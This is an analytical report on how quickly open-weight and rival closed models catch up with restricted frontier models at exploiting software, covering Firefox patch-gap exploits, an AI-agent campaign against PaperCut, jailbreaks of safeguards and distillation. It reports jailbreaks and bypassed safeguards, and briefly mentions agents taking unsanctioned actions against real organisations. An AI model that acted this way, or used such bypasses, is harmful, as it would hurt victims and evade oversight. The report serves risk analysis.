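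For an attacker who needs only one way in, the weaker models' results matter as much as Mythos Preview's eight exploits. Opus 4.6 built one exploit from the patches in two Firefox releases. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 equal to Opus 4.6 at hacking and found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow help with exploit development. This suggests that an open-weight model could have turned the occasional Firefox patch into an exploit in June, but the evidence is thin. One success in 18 flaws could be luck, nobody ran GLM-5.2 on the same patches, and the exploits worked on the engine alone, without the rest of the browser's protections.

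### Epoch AI's attack on six Firefox releases

Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, on the whole Firefox browser. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how the model attacked Firefox through its patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users. Mozilla puts security fixes into its public code before shipping them, and describes them there as ordinary improvements.

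Cornelißen (2026) describes the set-up in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*. For each Firefox release, GLM-5.3 had that version of the browser, a few simple tools and everything public on the release day. The researchers told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, then gave it no more help. The model worked out which changes fixed security flaws, and chose which flaws to use and how to combine them.

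The goal was to build a web page that reads a file from a visitor's computer and sends it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. A criminal could use such a page to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Each attempt had up to 48 hours, and the fastest took about 12. Computing cost about $1,000 per version.

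That price excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and experiments to build a realistic offline copy of the environment. Spread over six releases, that is at least $17,000 each. A criminal group would need some of the trial and error but not the offline copy, so an attack would probably cost it an amount between the two figures, and it could afford either.

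The six successes are weaker evidence than six separate tests would be, because three of the versions were small updates to the other three, and many of the same unshipped fixes probably applied to more than one version. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which GLM-5.3 rediscovered on its own in every attempt, so they involved some vulnerability discovery as well as n-day work.

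Epoch AI reported the second flaw, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. According to Cornelißen, the researchers expect the fix to make similar attacks "at least substantially more difficult". This fix alone may therefore have raised the capability an attacker needs above GLM-5.3's. About a week after the fix, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher than GLM-5.3 on exploit tests.

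The same set-up achieved nothing comparable against Google's Chrome after about $100,000 of spending. The comparable figure for Firefox is the total spent, not the $1,000 per release, so the researchers put about equal effort into both browsers. Ament and colleagues warn that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might still succeed. Chrome users who update late are also vulnerable. Anthropic's researchers gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about a recent Chrome flaw and one other known flaw, and Kumari reports that it combined the two flaws into an exploit for $20.40 and 20 minutes of human attention.

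No provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's own, stopped the Firefox work. The researchers presented it as a security exercise, but otherwise did what a real attacker would do. They worry most about router firmware and phone operating systems, where updates can take weeks or months to arrive.

### Forescout's easier tests

Tests of much simpler attacks show when open-weight models crossed the lowest thresholds. Forescout, a security vendor that stands to gain from alarm about AI, tested 50 models in 2025 on flaws in small programs. Of those models, 55% failed to identify a basic flaw and 93% failed to exploit one. A year later, every model it tested identified the flaws, and half built a working exploit.

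Those percentages exaggerate the progress, because the second round had only eight models, which Forescout chose from updated versions of the previous year's best and from models that did well on other tests. Forescout also let the models run commands themselves, whereas in 2025 a researcher had to carry out their instructions. Still, the open-weight models Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 built the easier exploit, and only Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 built the harder one. GPT-5.3-Codex refused both exploit tasks.

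The tie disappeared on real software. Forescout gave the models an old version of OpenNDS, a program that runs the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks, and asked each one five times to find a critical flaw. Opus 4.6 succeeded in three of the five runs, and one of the flaws it found was one that Forescout's own analysts had missed. DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded once. The other four open-weight models reported false flaws every time. A threshold based on small exercises would therefore give too early a date for when open-weight models become useful to attackers against most real targets.

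### Attacks with open-weight models

At least one large campaign has relied on an open-weight model. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes an investigation of it by GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet. On 31 August, one operator set a few hundred AI agents to attack PaperCut, print-management software that many schools and offices use. The agents built a test lab, wrote exploits for two flaws that had become public four days earlier, and got a list of targets from an internet scanning service.

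They broke into the first victim less than four hours after starting from an empty workspace. When the full campaign began the next morning, they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise counted 395 victims in 48 countries, about half of them schools. Ezra and Zhang describe the model as cheap and open-weight. They write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies. GLM-5.3's weights had come out about three days before the campaign, but that is not evidence that the operator used it.

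Google has confirmed part of this account. Network Security Magazine's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents to Build and Run Exploits* reports that Google found attackers had used language models to work backwards from the PaperCut patches in September.

Google also found a server running a program that compared website software before and after each security fix, wrote an attack and used it on sites that hadn't updated, all without human approval. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, the program used several language models, some running on the operator's own computers. Those were almost certainly open-weight, but that doesn't show which model wrote the attacks.

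Criminals use closed models as well. Forescout found that people on hacking forums had largely given up on models made for crime and instead recommended commercial services or open-weight models that run locally. Network Security Magazine describes a trade in stolen access to commercial models. An attacker who can buy stolen access may not need open weights.

### The disclosures of October 2026

In late October, an unusual number of critical flaws became public within days, in what people online called "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) names two of them: PHP2Shell, which affected the language behind about 70% of websites, and a flaw in GitLab, a service programmers use to store and manage code.

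Ezra and Zhang write that details of PHP2Shell's two flaws leaked before the patch, and that attacks reached decoy servers run by Amazon 12 hours before the fix and four days before the official disclosure. Successful break-ins followed within three days. Amazon's head of security wrote that AI makes it easier to turn a patch or a notice into an exploit, but this was a general remark and doesn't identify what these attackers used.

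Lambert also mentions the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which paused withdrawals at the end of the month after hackers were suspected of stealing billions. He considers the incident weak evidence of a new kind of harm, because cryptocurrency companies suffered large thefts long before AI could hack.

None of the three cases has a known link to an open-weight model. A wave of disclosures is not by itself evidence of more attacks, since defenders with closed models are also finding flaws and publishing fixes. The disclosures do give attackers more n-days to exploit.

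### Would an open Mythos have been "more or less fine"?

Uren (26 June 2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that trying to keep dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle", and that governments should improve security instead. His main example is a low-skilled attacker who, according to the security firm OALABS, used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. Uren thinks the same person could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a local computer. OALABS didn't test that, but it is plausible because the attacks mostly needed routine research and code.

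The case also shows that this attacker could use closed models. The two models flagged ten requests in more than 1,000 sessions, and he got past every flag. The threshold date for attacks at this level was therefore the day the closed models went on general sale.

Mythos Preview was different because Anthropic never put it on general sale. When Uren wrote, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, could not build complete exploits on ExploitBench, unlike Mythos Preview, so the restriction still kept a real capability from attackers. For exploit development, that ended about two months later, when GLM-5.3's weights came out. Uren also wrote that criminals couldn't simply ask open-weight models to run fully automated campaigns. Nine weeks later, the PaperCut operator came close to doing so.

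Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, argued in early October that if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more incidents but no sudden change in risk. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level of capability more than a month earlier and little had visibly changed.

He was arguing against predictions like that of the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic had warned that the consequences of such capabilities spreading "could be severe".

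After the October disclosures, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his view but was "nervous about it". He now expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it handles software, and he doubted that "fine" was the right word for that. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability rather than a catastrophe.

His original argument has a gap, because a calm September doesn't show that April would have been calm. By the time GLM-5.3 arrived, defenders had had almost five months to find and fix bugs with Mythos Preview. An April leak would have given attackers Mythos Preview before most of that work was done. How much worse the leak would have been depends on how many bugs defenders fixed in those months. Mozilla fixed hundreds, but by November maintainers of open-source projects had patched only about one in eight of the flaws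 that Anthropic had reported to them. For much open-source software, then, an April leak might not have been much worse than the August release.

One month was also too short to judge. During that month, the PaperCut campaign did serious harm to 395 organisations, though this was far from a collapse of public infrastructure. The record so far fits Lambert's qualified view better than either "fine" or "disaster", but it covers only about three months of open-weight models at this level.

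### What an exploit doesn't provide

A working exploit is only one part of an attack. Xiao and colleagues note that finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection also take time and money. Suppose a campaign takes six weeks, four of them spent on the exploit. If a model cuts those four weeks to two days, the campaign takes 16 days and the attacker can run about 2.6 times as many in the same period. Even an instant exploit would only triple the number, because the other two weeks of work remain.

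The remaining work depends heavily on the target. The PaperCut agents could look up their victims and attack them directly because the servers were on the open internet. The Firefox attack works only if people visit a particular page, and Lambert points out that an attacker has to set that up separately. Attacking one chosen bank is harder still, because the attacker can't move on to an easier victim.

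Attackers who use AI still make careless mistakes. The PaperCut operator told the agents not to attack 28 countries, but they ignored the instruction. The operator of the program that Google found had left the server open to the internet. OALABS learned about the break-ins at 14 companies from the attacker's own working files, which included his CV. Noisy attacks and mistakes like these help defenders and police, though often after the damage is done.

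Making money from an attack may be the hardest step to automate. *Navigating the 'new normal'*, a TechRadar article by the chief executive of the security company Intruder, describes an operator known as JadePuffer, whose AI agent broke into a server, stole passwords, moved through the network and encrypted 1,300 database records for ransom. The agent carried out every technical step of the extortion. But collecting a ransom is harder than demanding one, and the criminal then has to launder the money.

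### Threshold dates for different attackers

| Attacker and target | What the model must do | Closed model known to do it | Open-weight model known to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice attacking weakly defended companies, directing the model throughout | Fill in the steps the person can't do | Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, late 2025 | Qwen 3.6 by June 2026, in Uren's judgement |
| Novice attacking a small program with a textbook flaw | Write the exploit unaided | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 |
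| Criminal attacking internet-facing servers without the latest patch | Build an exploit within days and use it on hundreds of sites | No matching test | A cheap open-weight model, 31 August 2026 |
| Criminal attacking users of the current Firefox | Turn an unshipped fix into file theft | Mythos Preview, April 2026, on the engine alone | GLM-5.3, about 28 August 2026 |
| Skilled group attacking Windows machines | Build an exploit without source code | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None known |
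| Skilled group attacking users of the current Chrome | Turn an unshipped fix into file theft | No matching test | None known; GLM-5.3 failed |

Kimi K2.5's date is earlier than Opus 4.6's only because Forescout didn't include Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, so that row doesn't show that open-weight models were ahead. Open-weight models may also have reached each threshold earlier than its listed date. For example, GLM-5.2 might have managed some of the Firefox attacks in June if anybody had spent $100,000 trying, although its failure on Anthropic's exploit tests makes that unlikely.

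The Windows row most needs testing. Xiao and colleagues have described their method in detail, and the 21 patches are public. Each success with Mythos Preview cost about $2,000. At that price, an institute could run GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on all 21 patches for less than Epoch AI spent on Firefox.

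## Counting rival closed-model developers

If another company sells an equally capable closed model to the public, attackers don't have to wait for an open-weight one. Anthropic could decide who used Mythos Preview, but it could not control what OpenAI released.

### Sixteen days in April

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 71.4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 68.6%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, succeeded in 52.4%. The 2.8-point difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview is within the margin of error. It is also smaller than the difference between AISI's first score for Mythos Preview, 73%, and its later score of 68.6%.

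AISI also ran both models on "The Last Ones" and on a second cyber range, "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI updated its results in May, after Anthropic gave it a later version of Mythos Preview.

| Model | Complete runs of "The Last Ones" | Complete runs of "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 at first, 3 of 10 in May | None |
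| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The later Mythos Preview looks stronger, but ten runs are too few to confirm it. If it and GPT-5.5 were equally good at "The Last Ones", a gap as large as six against three would occur by chance more than a third of the time.

Anthropic's lead over its nearest closed rival was 16 days on short tasks and simulated networks, but between two and three months on exploit development. GPT-5.5 scored well below Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, and no OpenAI model beat Mythos Preview there until GPT-5.6 Sol in late June. Open-weight models took longer to catch up, at 3.7 months on the simulated network (Kimi K3) and 4.7 months on exploits (GLM-5.3).

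OpenAI can't have copied Mythos Preview in 16 days, so it must have trained GPT-5.5 in parallel, before Anthropic's announcement. AISI thinks hacking skill is emerging as a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If so, further increases could follow quickly (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*), and any company with a leading coding model could be the next to catch up.

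### The lead from June to November

By late July, four publicly released closed models had finished "The Last Ones", according to UK AISI and CAISI. The table lists the later releases with a published hacking result.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 10 June | Claude Mythos 5 | 78.0% on ExploitBench | Z.ai |
| Late June | GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.5% on ExploitBench | Z.ai |
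| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 100% on ExploitBench | OpenAI |
| By October | Gemini 4 Argon | 12 of 12 network scenarios | Irregular |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 89.6% of 1,829 known flaws rediscovered | Anthropic |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs of "Zero Energy" | AISI |

OpenAI took a clear lead in September. SecurityWeek reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra found two zero-days on its own while working on recently disclosed flaws. Outside testing also showed a large jump. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% on its network scenarios, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On FrontierCyber, Irregular's set of hard research problems, Astra solved 63% of the easy problems, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% at each level. Neither model solved any problems in the top "Elite"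 category.

Google had roughly caught up within two months. Its Gemini 4 Argon did about as well as Astra on Irregular's network scenarios, although the two models didn't attempt exactly the same scenarios.

Neither Meta nor xAI, which makes the Grok models, seems to have a published score that would place it in the table. Meta's models have at least some real skill, because the company has said they hacked real systems during testing, as Anthropic's did (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)). The table may therefore undercount the companies close to the lead.

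Public evidence doesn't show who led at the end of November. Anthropic compared Mythos 5.2 with its own Opus 5.5, which rediscovered 81.3% of the same flaws with its safeguards off, so Mythos 5.2 cut the number missed from about 340 to about 190. The only comparison with other companies in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) comes from an unnamed security firm, which told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. That suggests Mythos led, but confirming it would also require the number of bugs that the other models found and Mythos missed.

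AISI's "Zero Energy" results, by contrast, cover only OpenAI's models. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security. AISI expects to test other companies' models on the range. Until it does, the results measure OpenAI's progress but can't show how far it leads other developers.

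These tests depend on companies giving evaluators access. In September, Kelly (2026) wrote in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests for the first time. AISI did test the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release in November.

### What a rival's release ends

A rival's release ends the first company's control over who gets the capability, but doesn't by itself give attackers access. If the rival also restricts its model to approved customers, more defenders get access and attackers still have none. A hospital that Anthropic had not invited into Project Glasswing gained from GPT-5.5, which it could buy on the same day as everyone else.

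GPT-5.5 was on general sale through ChatGPT and OpenAI's API, so its safeguards were the only obstacle for attackers. AISI's specialists took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method that bypassed the safeguards on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its protections, but AISI could not check the final version because of a configuration problem. An expert criminal might therefore have been able to use GPT-5.5's full hacking ability soon after 23 April. Less skilled attackers would probably have been limited to the weaker abilities that the safeguards allowed.

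OpenAI's safeguards appear to have improved since. *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would need about eight attempts for an even chance of at least one success, compared with one or two against GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts that it considers risky, so repeated attempts carry a risk that they don't with an open-weight model. OpenAI also measured these refusal rates itself, on jailbreaks that it already knew about.

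In addition to refusals, Anthropic uses a fallback model. When the filters on its public model, Claude Fable 5.2, block a hacking request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Opus 4.8 scores lower on ExploitBench than the open-weight GLM-5.3, so an attacker who can't get past Fable's filters is better off using GLM-5.3. As long as the filters work, the release of Fable 5.2 doesn't shorten the head start.

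Developers can withdraw a closed model after release, unlike open weights. In June Anthropic withdrew its Mythos-class models worldwide after an American export control order, according to iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*. Customers regained access after the restrictions ended on 30 June. A government or developer that discovers a broken safeguard can cut off access in the same way, though this doesn't undo what attackers have already done.

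### Pressure to release, and matching restrictions

A developer that restricts a model loses sales, and the restriction protects less once a rival sells something similar. After the GPT-5.5 results, The Decoder argued that Anthropic could perhaps have skipped the extra caution, and mentioned critics who suspect the real reason for the slow rollout was a shortage of computing power. The argument about caution holds for small networks without defences, but not for exploits, where Mythos Preview could still do things that GPT-5.5 couldn't.

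Anthropic's own restrictions have loosened in some ways since April:

- In June it put Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with hacking tasks blocked, on general sale (Claims Journal's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026)).
- In November it cut the number of hacking-related blocks by about 60% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Anthropic says that the safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean that it now blocks fewer harmless requests. An outside test would have to confirm that.
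- It also let business customers outside its verification programme use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws.

None of these steps proves that competition was the cause. Anthropic may have become better at telling defenders from attackers, and a code scanner gives a customer much less freedom than direct access to the model.

There is also evidence of restraint. OpenAI delayed Astra while it reviewed its safety practices after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Axios reports, and it first released GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra only to a limited group of customers. By November, OpenAI and Anthropic had much the same arrangement, with a filtered model for the public and fuller access for vetted defenders. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that strong safeguards are what "allows us to make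 it available to all users". The companies seem to have copied each other's restrictions or reached them separately, rather than agreed on them, so either could drop them without the other.

The number of rivals matters because any one of them could release an equally capable model without effective safeguards. Suppose each has a 10% chance of doing so in any three months. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 27% with three rivals and 41% with five. Companies under competitive pressure probably don't decide independently, since one company's release makes the next one easier to justify.

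### The earliest of three dates

For a given capability, the defenders' head start ends on the earliest of these dates:

- R, when a rival releases an equally capable closed model that attackers can use, because it has no restrictions or its safeguards fail
- O, when a developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model
- L, when somebody steals or leaks the original model

If defenders got access on date D, then

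head start = min(R, O, L) − D

The table applies the rule to Mythos Preview, counting from its announcement and assuming that nobody stole it.

| Capability | Rival's release | Open-weight release | Head start if the rival's safeguards fail | Head start if they hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing an undefended company network in some runs | GPT-5.5, 23 April | Kimi K3, about 27 July | 16 days | 3.7 months |
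| Building complete exploits for a browser engine | GPT-5.6 Sol, late June at the earliest | GLM-5.3, about 28 August | At least 2.5 months | 4.7 months |

Which of the last two columns applies depends on the attacker. Given AISI's six hours, the shorter figures seem right for an expert group. For a novice, the longer figure in the first row is safer to assume than it looks. GPT-5.5 could still be misused in small, harmless-looking pieces, but a novice could hardly have steered it through a whole network that way. A bank that expects expert attackers should plan on the shorter figures and not count on any extra time.

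The date of a theft is the hardest to estimate, and theft becomes more likely as access widens. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 organisations can use a restricted model, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per month of having an account stolen. The chance of at least one theft is then 18% in the first month and 61% over 4.7 months. A stolen account is much less useful than stolen weights, because the developer can monitor it and shut it down.

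The rule counts only people who intend to attack. Restricting who can use a model doesn't stop it from doing harm during tests. In one of its own hacking evaluations, AISI found that agents running Mythos 5, which Anthropic had kept from the public, took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

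## Finding out why open-weight models catch up

How soon an open-weight model catches up with a closed one depends on how its developers trained it to find and exploit vulnerabilities. They may have used distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a stronger closed model. They may have trained it on hacking tasks that a program can grade automatically. Both methods need chips, and both get easier as researchers publish what they know.

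A forecaster has to judge which of these causes matters most, because the answer affects what happens when a closed developer withholds its best model. Withholding it delays open-weight models if they gain their skill mostly by copying, but not if they gain it mostly through practice.

### How copying a model works

To distil a strong language model into a weaker one, a developer sends the stronger model many requests, saves the replies, and adjusts the weaker model's weights until it tends to produce similar replies. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls this a legitimate and widely used method, since developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

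How much skill transfers depends on what the developer collects:

- Final answers teach little about method. The answer to a capture-the-flag task is a short piece of text, and a model that has memorised it is no better at the next task.
- Reasoning traces, in which the stronger model works through a problem in writing, show how it got there.
- Tool-use records list each command the model ran and what came back. A 60-step record contains 60 examples of deciding what to do next.
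- Marks are useful too. The stronger model can grade the weaker one's attempts, or write new tasks for it to practise on.

Coding and general reasoning transfer well from closed models because those models routinely answer such requests, and habits learned on one programming task, such as reading the error message before changing the code, help with the next. Hacking should transfer less well because closed models refuse or filter many requests that would produce a finished exploit. This may be why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at exploits than at coding.

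Hidden reasoning is another obstacle. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind answers it had already given and write it out step by step. These reconstructions may differ from the reasoning that produced the answers.

Copying probably also works less well for long attacks. Records of successful runs contain few mistakes, so they give the weaker model few examples of how to recover from one. GLM-5.2 lost track of Irregular's longer attacks, which fits this explanation, but a model trained without copying could fail in the same way.

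### What the American developers allege

In February 2026 OpenAI told members of the House committee on China that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models", Defense One (2026) reports. The same month Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges alleged | What the requests sought | How Anthropic traced them |
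|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions | Account data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Account data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Infrastructure, and timing that fitted MiniMax's product plans |

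Hacking is not among the skills listed. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, about what a busy programmer might produce in a few weeks, which helps explain why they were hard to spot. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic says that it has high confidence in the attribution and that other companies saw the same actors on their platforms. Outsiders can't check the totals and descriptions it published because it didn't release the underlying records. It also competes with the three developers and campaigns for the export controls that the accusation supports. None of the three seems to have answered in detail. Fortune (2026) described a dispute over what counts as theft and what is standard industry practice.

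The American government made the same accusation on 23 April. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, accused entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale campaigns. His memo named no company, but in July he alleged that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable.

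The dates make it unlikely that Fable 5 contributed much to Kimi K3. Allowing for the June export restrictions, Fable 5 was on general sale for only about three weeks before Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Moonshot could have used it to refine a nearly finished model, or had some other access to it, but most of Kimi K3's training must have happened earlier. Older Claude models could still have contributed, as Anthropic's February accusation implies.

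Z.ai, whose GLM models have twice been the best open-weight models at hacking, was not among the three developers that Anthropic accused. But in June the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8". Z.ai did not reply to Axios, which reported the remark. Graphistry had just tested the model on 59 security-investigation tasks, and it solved 28. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) notes that this tied some closed set-ups, while Claude Opus in Graphistry's own harness solved 35. A similar score is weak evidence of copying, since two models can reach similar scores in different ways.

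In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GLM-5.2 tends to identify itself as Claude. That fits with distillation, but the model could also have picked up the name from the many texts on the public web that Claude wrote. He adds that distilled models do better on benchmarks than on unusual tasks, so benchmarks understate how far behind they are. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 fell well short of Opus 4.6 on a private coding test, which fits this prediction, but ordinary over-training on public benchmarks would produce the same pattern.

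The amount each lab allegedly copied also doesn't match how well its models hack. MiniMax allegedly collected nearly four times as much as Moonshot and more than 80 times as much as DeepSeek, yet no MiniMax model has ranked first among open-weight models in the tests used to measure the lag. Anthropic can only count the copying it detected, so the true order may be different.

### Models that beat their supposed teachers

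*Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) disputes the White House memo's claim that copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original". GLM 5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus are both said to be distillations of Claude Opus 4.6, but both beat it on Lebovic's ten unpublished flaws. A small Qwen model that can run on a laptop when compressed also did better than Opus 4.6 on some of them.

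Lebovic doesn't deny that the copying happened. He argues that a distilled model can exceed the model it learned from, and there are at least three ways this could happen:

- The developer can keep only the successes. If the stronger model solves a task 30% of the time, four attempts will include at least one success 76% of the time. A weaker model trained on those successes may end up solving more than 30%.
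- It can learn from several models and combine their strengths.
- It can get further training that has nothing to do with any other model.

Only the last of these would be evidence against distillation as the main cause, and Lebovic's scores don't show which is correct. His result does show that a copy can outperform the model it was copied from. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 still beat GLM 5.1 on the same test, so he agrees that closed models lead.

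Iozzo found that GLM-5.1 owed its bug-finding skill to post-training, the training a developer adds after building the base model. *GLM-5.3*, a review of the benchmarks, lists Z.ai's own CyberGym results as 23.5% for GLM-4.7, 43.2% for GLM-5 and 68.7% for GLM-5.1. The last two models share a base, so post-training alone added about 25 points. But distillation normally happens during post-training, so the gain could come from copying, practice or both.

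### Practice on tasks that a program can mark

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The method suits hacking because a program can often check the result. It also doesn't require access to a stronger model.

Practice does need some initial success to reinforce. A model that succeeds at a task once in 1,000 attempts has less than a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, while a model that succeeds once in 50 has an 87% chance. Distillation can therefore help by raising the success rate from almost nothing to a few percent, after which practice can raise it further. Partial credit, such as ExploitBench's tiers, also helps a weak model get started.

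OpenAI tried this in 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated a skilled attacker with a computing budget of several million dollars and OpenAI's own training software. They trained the larger version of gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag tasks, mostly from school and college competitions, and blocked web pages that contained solutions. Then they tested it on professional-level tasks and five simulated networks.

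The training raised the score on professional tasks only slightly, within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat OpenAI's closed model o3. Every model, including o3, scored zero on the simulated networks unless the researchers gave it hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional task to solve 75% of them at least once.

They also tried distillation, training gpt-oss on successful runs from a forerunner of o3. In another version, gpt-oss first reworded the runs in its own style. Neither version helped. This is the most direct published test of whether hacking skill transfers through distillation, but it was small. The runs came from the easier tasks, and OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss heavily, so the model may have had little left to gain from them.

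Most of gpt-oss's failures had little to do with security. It managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches. The researchers say one limit of their study was its small training set, which had no real zero-days. OpenAI used the results in deciding to release the model, so it had a reason to accept a low estimate of the model's maximum capability. It did publish the method in enough detail for others to question it.

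A year later, Z.ai got a very different result with GLM-5.3, which has the same base as GLM-5.2. Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie puts that base at 743 billion parameters (KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*). Z.ai added data and practice environments that rewarded the model for finding flaws. The company expected the model to get better at finding them, but its skill at exploiting them rose fastest. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model's ExploitBench score doubled, which Z.ai hadn't intended.

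Z.ai also had far more practice material than OpenAI's 264 tasks. According to baeke.info, Z.ai's software generates task environments in bulk. One AI agent confirms that each task can be solved, and the company writes the checking program without showing it the reference solution. Z.ai then looks through the model's attempts for shortcuts that would earn a reward without doing the work, and closes them.

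Comparing GLM-5.3 with Kimi K3 is one way to judge whether the security training mattered. In Z.ai's own tests, the two score about the same on general work, with 88.2 and 88.3 on Terminal Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, and 66.9 and 67.5 on DeepSWE, which tests software engineering (*GLM-5.3*, the model card). But GLM-5.3 scores 22 points higher on ExploitBench. General coding skill can't explain that gap. Copying closed models is also a poor explanation, because their filters block exploits and Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale. Some exploit records may have leaked through GPT-5.5, whose safeguards AISI's specialists broke in six hours, but GLM-5.3 scores higher than GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench.

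Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench even though Moonshot says it filtered hacking material out of the training. General improvement can evidently also produce exploit skill, but later. K3.1 Pro's weights came out about ten weeks after GLM-5.3's, so Z.ai's security training made this level of skill available at most ten weeks sooner.

A second estimate gives a similar figure. If GLM-5.3 had come out in August with only Kimi K3's exploit skill, it would have matched closed models from February to early April, a lag of roughly five to seven months. Its actual lag was 4.7 months. Security training therefore seems to have shortened the lag by a few weeks to two months.

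### Chips, and methods that anyone can read

Practice on long tasks takes a lot of computing. If a model had two hours to write per attempt, at the 115 tokens a second that Z.ai assumes for GLM-5.3, one attempt at every task in a set the size of ExploitGym (869 tasks) could produce about 720 million tokens. Making 100 attempts at each task could produce about 72 billion, which would take about a week with 1,000 copies of the model running at once, or a month with 250. The model also has to learn from the attempts, which takes more chips.

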